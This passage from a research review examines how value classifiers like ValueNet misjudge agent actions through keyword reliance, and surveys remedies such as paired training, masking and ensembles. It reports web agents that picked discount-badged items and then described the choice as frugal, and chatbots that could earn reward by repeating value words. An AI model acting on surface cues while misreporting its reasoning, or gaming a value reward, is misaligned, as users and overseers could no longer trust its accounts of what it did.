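The independence assumption is doubtful because actions for the same scenario tend to share wording. If all nine worse actions mention the safety alarm, the word may inflate all of their scores or none. The agent chooses badly 5% of the time if the errors always occur together, and up to 9 × 5% = 45% of the time if they never do. The average error rate on single actions is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how often the agent will choose badly.

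Choosing the highest-scoring action also makes ordinary errors larger. Suppose ten actions are equally good on a value, and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average size of 0.19, like ValuePilot's. The highest score will then be about 0.37 too high on average, nearly twice the typical error. Generating more candidates improves the agent's chance of finding a good action, but it also makes this error larger because the agent is more likely to find a phrase that the classifier overrates.

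### Value scores as a training reward

Training a model with a reward based on value scores works like repeated selection, because the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. Qiu and colleagues used scores from the ValueNet classifier to train two older chatbot models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, in this way. The training conversations came from PERSONA-CHAT, in which each speaker has a profile of at least five sentences, such as "I like to ski".

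The classifier gives ten value scores to every profile sentence and to every reply the chatbot generates. The training algorithm multiplies a reply's ten scores by the corresponding scores of each profile sentence, adds up the products, and keeps the sentence with the highest sum, r. The reward for a positive match is r raised to a power that grows each time a reply matches the same sentence, which discourages the chatbot from repeating itself. If r is 0.8, the reward is 0.64 when one reply matches the sentence and 0.41 per reply when three do.

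For negative matches, the printed formula subtracts at least 100 points for a slight mismatch (−0.1) but only one point for complete opposition (−1). This may well be a misprint. If the software did work this way, a small keyword error in a match score near zero could outweigh every other reward in the conversation.

The reward doesn't depend on whether a reply describes conduct that fits the profile. If "family" raises the benevolence score wherever it appears, a chatbot whose profile mentions four children can earn reward by mentioning family in any context. The evaluation couldn't detect this either, because none of its measures tested whether the reply expressed the right values. It measured how often the model picked the real next line from a list of candidates, how well it predicted that line, and how many words its own reply shared with it.

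The reward raised DialoGPT's accuracy at picking the correct line from 20.2% to 21.0%, and GPT-2's from 14.5% to 16.4%. With reworded profiles, DialoGPT's gain was larger, from 15.8% to 18.8%. This is weak evidence against the idea that the reward only taught the model to copy words from the profile, since a reworded profile should share fewer words with the conversation. But a reworded profile can still contain other keywords for the same value, so the result doesn't rule out a more general reliance on value words.

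### A value utility for game characters

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value*, used a ValueNet classifier to choose among actions directly. Their agents play characters in LIGHT, a fantasy text game in which people had recorded conversations and actions. A general model ranks the possible next moves and removes the physically impossible ones. The value classifier then reranks the top three by comparing each move with the character's description:

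u = √( Σ (character's score − move's score)² )

where the sum runs over Schwartz's ten values. The paper calls u a utility to maximise, but it is a distance, so the best move should be the one with the smallest u. The software presumably handles this correctly, since the reranking improved the results.

Reranking raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 54.5% to 56.4% in familiar settings and from 55.4% to 57.5% in new ones. It improved the choice of dialogue by only 0.3 points in both settings. An action counted as correct if the human player had taken it, so this evaluation is closer to measuring conduct than the chatbot evaluation.

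Even so, it probably can't separate wording from conduct. Actions in LIGHT follow short templates built on verbs such as "give", "steal", "hug" and "hit". "Steal" nearly always means stealing there, so a keyword rule would usually give the same answer as a careful reader. Misleading words can occur far more easily in free text, where the reranking helped least.

This rule also has a weakness that a weighted sum lacks. The same classifier scores the character and the action, so a shared keyword can make them look alike. A guard whose description mentions safety would seem well suited to any action that mentions it, even dismantling a safety barrier.

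### Choosing prompts by value score

In Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, value scores select a prompt instead of an action. The target model, an uncensored version of Wizard-Vicuna-13B, continued 1,000 everyday dialogues. A classifier trained on ValueNet checked for each value before and after the continuation. A prompt's score on a value is

gained + kept − lost − 0.5 × absent throughout

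rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where each term is a number of dialogues.

A plain request for a short response scored 0.57 on average over the ten values. A request for a short response that "aligns with the value", followed by the value's name, scored 0.83. For security, the classifier found the value in 529 dialogues with the first request and 876 with the second.

The better prompt names the value, so the target model can easily repeat it. A reply like "Security matters to me too" might count as a gain even if the model does nothing to make anyone safer. Abbo and Belpaeme don't report having people read the replies, so we can't tell from the score whether a model gives safer advice or only talks about security. They acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the classifier.

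The classifier's F1 was 0.66 on ValueNet's test set, which contains short scenarios rather than dialogues. The prompt's improvement was largest for self-direction, which the classifier labels correctly only 52% of the time, and smallest for conformity, which it labels correctly 82% of the time. This pattern could be a coincidence, because conformity may be hard to express in a short reply.

The figures for the original dialogues are more suspicious. Before any steering, the classifier found an average of four of the ten values in two turns of everyday conversation, including universalism in 598 of the 1,000 dialogues. By contrast, about half of the news and manifesto sentences in ValueEval'24 expressed none of nineteen values. The two kinds of text differ, but the classifier may well be finding values where there are none, as one would expect if its training data contained few ordinary sentences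 labelled as unrelated.

Abbo and Belpaeme suggest that software for improving prompts could use their score as its target. Such software tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it would tend to keep prompts that score well because of the classifier's errors. Their scoring adds to this risk because it gives a reply that opposes a value, such as security, the same score as one that doesn't involve it, and gives full credit to a reply misread as supporting the value.

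### An earlier test with moral scores

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) measured conduct better in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, though they used a moral-judgement model instead of a value classifier. They labelled morally good and bad actions in 25 text adventure games. Their agent learned to earn points in the games, while a language model trained on the ETHICS data flagged actions that seemed immoral and made the agent less likely to choose them. This reduced immoral behaviour without lowering the agent's performance.

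The annotations describe what happens in the game, so an agent couldn't appear well behaved just by choosing pleasantly worded actions. Behaviour improved further when the researchers replaced the moral-judgement model with the annotations themselves. The model's mistakes had therefore made behaviour worse, but the comparison doesn't show how many of them involved keywords.

### Why a flawed score may still be good enough

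A defender of these systems could argue that an agent doesn't need accurate scores, as long as the best available action scores highest. Qiu and colleagues similarly write that the LIGHT agents' preferences depend on which option has the higher utility, not on the numbers themselves.

This reply is stronger when both options contain the keyword. Suppose the robot's first option had been "Find out what set off the safety alarm" and the word "safety" raised both security scores by 1. The first score would rise from +0.6 to the maximum of +1, and the second from −0.8 to +0.2. The totals would be 0.78 and 0.54, so the robot would still investigate the alarm. Actions for the same situation often involve the same objects, so keyword errors could often cancel in this way.

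When a shared keyword adds the same error to every action's score, the error doesn't affect the ranking under a weighted sum, but it can affect the choice under the other rules. ValuePilot's match term counts harms to an important value at 40% of their size and benefits at full size, so an error that moves two scores from negative to positive also gives that value more influence on the choice. Under the distance rule used for the LIGHT characters, the error can reverse the ranking. If a character scores +0.5 on security and two moves deserve +0.4 and −0.2, the first move is closer to the character's score. If a shared keyword adds 0.6 to both moves, they score +1.0 and +0.4, and the second is closer.

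A coarse score can also be useful for screening out bad options, as long as something else makes the final choice. Suppose a value classifier rejects each of nine harmful actions with a probability of 95%, and a separate system would choose any given harmful action that gets through with a probability of 10%. The chance of a harmful choice is then at most

9 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 4.5%

compared with 37% in the earlier example. This assumes that the two systems make independent mistakes. Two language models that learned from similar text could easily be misled by the same phrase, in which case the second would offer less protection.

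This reply is fairly convincing for an agent with a few short, similar options, like the LIGHT characters. It is much weaker when a language model writes the options in free text, because some may include justifications such as "for everyone's safety" while others don't.

### Observed errors and predicted ones

No published experiment seems to have shown an agent choosing a worse action because a keyword misled its value classifier. The example of the robot that switches off the alarm is a prediction based on ValuePilot's formulas and an invented scoring error, and the 37% figure depends on an assumed error rate. The studies that used ValueNet classifiers reported improvements, but their measures would mostly have missed this kind of harm.

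The closest observed case involves a different kind of agent and a different surface cue. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four web agents everyday tasks on copies of real websites and told them what their user valued. When the user valued frugality and wanted headphones, the agents consistently took the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. They then justified the purchase as frugal. Instead of comparing prices, the agents treated the badge as a sign of a low price, much as a value classifier can treat the word "safety" as a sign of security.

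The badges also seemed to shorten the search. When told to follow a value, an agent using GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps in tasks with promotional badges and 5.9 in tasks without them. Only six of the fourteen tasks had badges, so other differences between the tasks could explain part of this gap, although the effect remained after the researchers controlled for task type.

Prompts that named a value moved the agents towards choices that suited it, but the agents sometimes didn't act on the reasoning they gave. Agents told to respect tradition planned to look for family-owned or long-established cafes, then filtered by star rating and took the first result. These errors show that an agent can act on a surface cue while describing its choice in terms of the right value. They can't be used to estimate the error rate of systems like ValuePilot, because these agents had no value classifier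 and didn't add up scores.

ValuePilot's questionnaire could easily be adapted to test directly whether keyword errors cause harm. The item "For fairness, you suggest that everyone vote" could be shortened to "You suggest that everyone vote", which removes the keyword but keeps the meaning. A second version, "For fairness, you announce that your own choice wins", would use the keyword to describe an unfair action. If ValuePilot often ranked the unfair action above the plain vote for users who care about fairness, and people ranked the two the other way round, that would demonstrate harm.

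## Changes to training and input meant to reduce keyword reliance

The most direct remedy for a keyword shortcut is to train the model on sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Counterfactual data augmentation produces such sentences by making small edits to existing ones so that the correct label changes. For example, the model trains on both "She put the safety rail back on the platform" and an edited version, "She took the safety rail off the platform".

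### Training on pairs

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sentences in a training set contain "safety". The table shows how adding partners changes the link between the word and the label.

| Training set | With "safety": serve security / don't | Without "safety": serve security / don't |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 / 20 (80% serve it) | 20 / 880 (2%) |
| Partners added for the 100 "safety" sentences | 100 / 100 (50%) | 20 / 880 (2%) |
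| Partners added for all 1,000 sentences | 100 / 100 (50%) | 900 / 900 (50%) |

In the original set, a model can label 80% of the sentences containing "safety" correctly from that word alone. After the first round of rewriting, it can label only half of them correctly this way, so it has to use the rest of the sentence. The word still makes the security label much more likely (50% against 2%), which seems reasonable, since "safety" is good evidence that a sentence relates to security.

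Writing partners for all 1,000 sentences removes even that link, but some sentences, such as "The shop opens at nine", need more than a small edit to serve security. Half of the training sentences would also then serve security, so without a correction the model would find that value far too often in ordinary text.

Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton tested the method on film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). Crowd workers reversed the sentiment of each review while changing as little as possible. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both kinds did well on both and relied less on irrelevant cues such as a film's genre. Testing on edited reviews can detect keyword reliance because they keep most of the original words but have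 the opposite label. However, similar workers wrote the edits for training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning how these workers edit.

Later results on texts from new sources were mixed, and Nitish Joshi and He He offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). A model learns from the words that editors change, but may fail to learn other useful signs that they leave alone. Narrow edits can also strengthen misleading links already in the data. To make a sentence harmful to security, for example, most editors might have someone "remove" or "switch off" something. The model could then score "He removed the broken glass from the playground" as harmful. It would also get little practice with sentences like "He checked the locks so that his brother could break in later", where only the purpose makes the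 act harmful.

Nobody seems to have published a test of paired training on a classifier of Schwartz's values, even since 2025. ETHICS and *Moral Stories* contain moral-judgement pairs of roughly the right form, but a good score from a model trained on either doesn't show how much the pairing helped. To find out, researchers could train one value classifier on 5,000 pairs and another on 10,000 unpaired sentences, then test both on rewrites by different writers, with and without the keyword.

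### Masking and balancing keywords

Masking takes less work than rewriting. Before training, a program deletes every word in a value lexicon from the text or replaces it with a blank. If "safety" is blanked out of a text about someone taking a rail off a platform, the text still describes what the person did, and the model has to learn from that description.

But in some sentences, such as "She is in charge of safety", only the keyword points to security. A model that can't see "safety" should guess that such a sentence doesn't serve security. In the original training set above, it would be right about only 20% of these sentences, compared with 80% for a model that sees the word.

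A visible blank marks where a value word used to be, so the model can learn to associate blanks with security just as easily as it learned to associate "safety" with it. Blanking out some ordinary words too would weaken this cue. Synonyms and related words such as "guard" and "alarm" remain unless they are on the list of words to blank out, but a longer list removes more of the text's meaning.

Masking keywords would probably lower scores most for the values that classifiers detect best. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, DeBERTa's F1 is 0.578 for protecting nature, which has a distinctive vocabulary, and 0.218 for freedom of action, which doesn't, even though protecting nature appears in fewer test sentences (2.0% versus 3.5%). If masking words like "climate" and "conservation" lowered the score for protecting nature, the drop alone wouldn't show whether the model had lost a shortcut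 or legitimate evidence.

Balancing leaves the words in and changes how much each sentence counts. If each of the 20 "safety" sentences that don't serve security counts four times, the two labels have equal weight. The cost is noisier training, which a standard formula for the effective number of examples can estimate:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 160² / (80 × 1² + 20 × 4²) = 64

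The 100 sentences then carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. Labelling errors can also count for more. If 5 of the 20 have the wrong label, they make up 5% of the "safety" sentences before balancing but 12.5% of their weight afterwards. Balancing also requires counterexamples in the data. If every "safety" sentence there serves security, no weighting can break the link, but an editor can still write a counterexample.

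### More text and moral knowledge

Another remedy gives the model more text without changing the labels. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* compares three amounts of text on the ValueEval'24 data: the sentence alone, a window with up to two sentences on either side, and the document. For the trained DeBERTa models, "document" means as much of the surrounding text as fits within a fixed limit. The three larger models received a prompt with definitions of the nineteen values instead of training.

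The researchers also wrote 58 short notes containing definitions, annotation advice and contrasts between similar values. In the "notes" conditions, a search program adds the two notes closest in meaning to its query. The table gives macro-F1.

| Model | Sentence | Sentence and notes | Window | Document | Document and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base, trained | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
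| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, prompted | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.193 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large 123B, prompted | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

The document helps both trained models and hurts all three prompted ones, though it hurts Mistral only very slightly. The notes help every model in every condition, by 0.013 to 0.030. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well use long documents better.

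The best result, 0.314, is almost the same as the 0.315 that an older version of DeBERTa reached in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, on the same test sentences and without any context or notes. The training settings also differed, so this doesn't disprove the gains within the table, but it does suggest that ordinary choices about models and training matter about as much as the extra text.

A control experiment replaced the two selected notes with two random ones. DeBERTa-v3-base, retrained with random notes, scored 0.311 with the document, almost the same as with relevant notes. For Gemma, random notes made almost no difference with a window or document, while relevant notes raised its score by about 0.02 more than random ones. DeBERTa's result is slight evidence against the crudest kind of keyword counting, since random notes are full of value words unrelated to the sentence. But DeBERTa's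 input marked where the target sentence began and ended, so the model could have learned to ignore value words in the notes and still count them in the sentence.

Some individual errors do look like keyword errors. Given only a sentence reporting that house prices rose by less than 1% in a year, DeBERTa detected achievement, apparently because of the language about rising prices. With the document and notes, it correctly found no value. In an article about immigration, a note on societal security helped DeBERTa label a minister's statement correctly, but the notes misled it on another sentence, about handling irregular arrivals better. DeBERTa had correctly found only respect for rules in that sentence, and the notes led it to add societal security. The search picks notes by similarity, so it can return a security note for a sentence on a security topic even if the sentence doesn't express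 that value.

Overall, the changes helped only slightly more often than they hurt. Among sentences whose labels changed when DeBERTa-v3-base received the document, 25% became fully correct and 18% stopped being correct. For the notes, the figures were 23% and 20%.

None of these scores measures keyword reliance. A document about crime gives a model more context but also more security words, and either could raise F1. The results for individual values don't show which did. Tradition, which has a distinctive vocabulary, gained 0.086 from the document, while freedom of thought, which is abstract, lost 0.003. If context mainly replaced keywords, values without a distinctive vocabulary should have gained the most. The study also merges attained and constrained values into one label, so it can't detect when a model mistakes one for the other.

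A better test would put the same sentence, such as "The council will meet on Tuesday", into an article about policing and one about gardening. If the sentence's security score were higher in the policing article, the model would be responding to the article's topic.

### Thresholds, gates and ensembles

Other changes affect what happens to a model's probabilities after it has read the text. The usual rule assigns a value when its probability exceeds 0.5, which seldom happens for rare values. A lower threshold finds more of them at the cost of more false alarms. A gate is a first model that discards sentences it thinks express no value. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* reports these effects on macro-F1:

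| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, DeBERTa | 0.282 | 0.315 |
| Lower threshold, RoBERTa | 0.267 | 0.309 |
| Gate in front of a model with the same features | 0.316 | 0.302 |
| Three DeBERTa models averaged | 0.320 | 0.332 |

Yeste and Rosso got similar results with gates based on eight broad groups of values, such as openness to change. If the gate didn't detect a group in a sentence, the system removed every value in that group. The best gated system scored below the best single ungated model on seven of the eight groups, by 0.004 to 0.018. Ensembles of DeBERTa models gained up to 0.021. The largest gain the paper credits to threshold tuning, from 0.41 to 0.57 on one pair of groups, also includes the effect of added features. Tuning alone raised the baseline on that pair to 0.43, and it lowered the score on another pair from 0.42 to 0.38.

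A higher F1 on the same test set says nothing about shortcuts, as an extreme case shows. Imagine a model that sees only whether a sentence contains "safety". Of 1,000 sentences, 100 contain the word and 40 of those express security, as do 20 of the other 900. The model's best estimates are therefore 40% for sentences with the word and 2% for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5 it never finds security, and its F1 is 0. With a threshold of 0.3 it assigns security to all 100 "safety" sentences, and

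F1 = 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 60 + 20) = 0.50

where 60 is the number of false alarms and 20 the number of misses. F1 has risen by half a point on a scale of 0 to 1, and the model still reads only one word.

Averaging has a similar limit, because it mainly removes errors that the models don't share. If three models trained on the same sentences score a switched-off safety alarm at +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3, their average is +0.2, which still has the wrong sign. Combining models with different training may help more. For the group of values concerned with self-protection, adding a general-purpose language model to Yeste and Rosso's DeBERTa ensemble raised F1 from 0.342 to 0.353, so the two kinds of model probably make somewhat different errors. Nobody has checked whether combining them reduces keyword errors.

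A gate that filters sentences before they reach the classifier could make keyword reliance worse. Suppose the classifier alone would find 60% of the sentences about security, and the gate lets through 80% of those. The combined system finds only 48%. If the gate tends to reject sentences without an obvious value word, such as one about checking the gas line, those sentences never reach the classifier.

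Schwartz's circle of values can provide a softer constraint. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, leave the classifier unchanged and choose the set of values with the highest total score. Each value contributes its margin over the threshold, measured as a difference in log-odds. The total rises by up to 0.1 when close neighbours on the circle appear together, falls by 0.2 when opposing values do, and falls by 0.02 for each value after the first.

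This makes the chosen sets fit the circle better, and the benefit disappears when the researchers shuffle the order of the values. F1 stays about the same, but only because they chose the settings to keep it there. A set that fits the theory can still rest on a keyword error. Take "The national safety office lets its staff choose their own hours", which is about freedom of action. Suppose "safety" gives societal security a false margin of 1.25, while freedom of action has a correct margin of only 0.09. The two values are on opposite sides of the circle, so the totals are

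- both values: 1.25 + 0.09 − 0.20 − 0.02 = 1.12
- societal security alone: 1.25
- freedom of action alone: 0.09

The method keeps the error and drops the correct value. Separate thresholds would have kept both.

### The minimum test report

Before anyone uses value scores to choose actions, the classifier's developers should publish at least the results in this table, with separate figures for each value.

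| Test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Random texts of the kind the agent will score | Relevant texts missed, and irrelevant texts given a score |
| Situations written with and without the keyword, with the value served and not served | Both error rates, and the average change in score due to the keyword and to the meaning |
| Plain negation, double negation, negated harm and failure verbs | Errors for each type, with reversed signs counted separately |
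| Texts from a new source | The drop in score, beside that of a model trained on neither source |
| Sets of actions in which a worse action contains the keyword | How often the agent chooses a worse action |

Readers should set the expected scores, and the report should include how often they disagreed. The writers should not be the people who edited the training data. The developers should finalize the model, its thresholds and the rule for choosing actions before testing, since each can change which action is chosen.

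Finding no errors in a small test is weak evidence of reliability. When n independent tests produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). For a value tested on 100 situations without an error, that is 3%. If an agent chooses among one good action and nine worse ones, a 3% chance of error on each worse action would lead to a bad choice 24% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping that figure below 5% would require an error rate under 0.57% per action, and showing this would take about 530 tests without an error.

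A dataset with 100 situations for each of ten values, and four versions of each situation, would have 4,000 sentences. With three readers per sentence, it would need 12,000 judgements, which is feasible given that Qiu and colleagues collected at least 85,000 for ValueNet.

The test on sets of actions is the most important one for an agent, because it doesn't assume that errors are independent. If sixty sets of ten actions produced no bad choices, that would put the rate of bad choices below about 5%, using roughly as much text as the 530 single tests. The sets should come from the same source as the agent's real options. If a language model writes those options, it should also write the test options, including justifications like "for everyone's safety", and people should judge which action is best without seeing the scores. Developers would need new sets after any retraining, because a model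 retrained until it passes the old ones may have learned only their wording.
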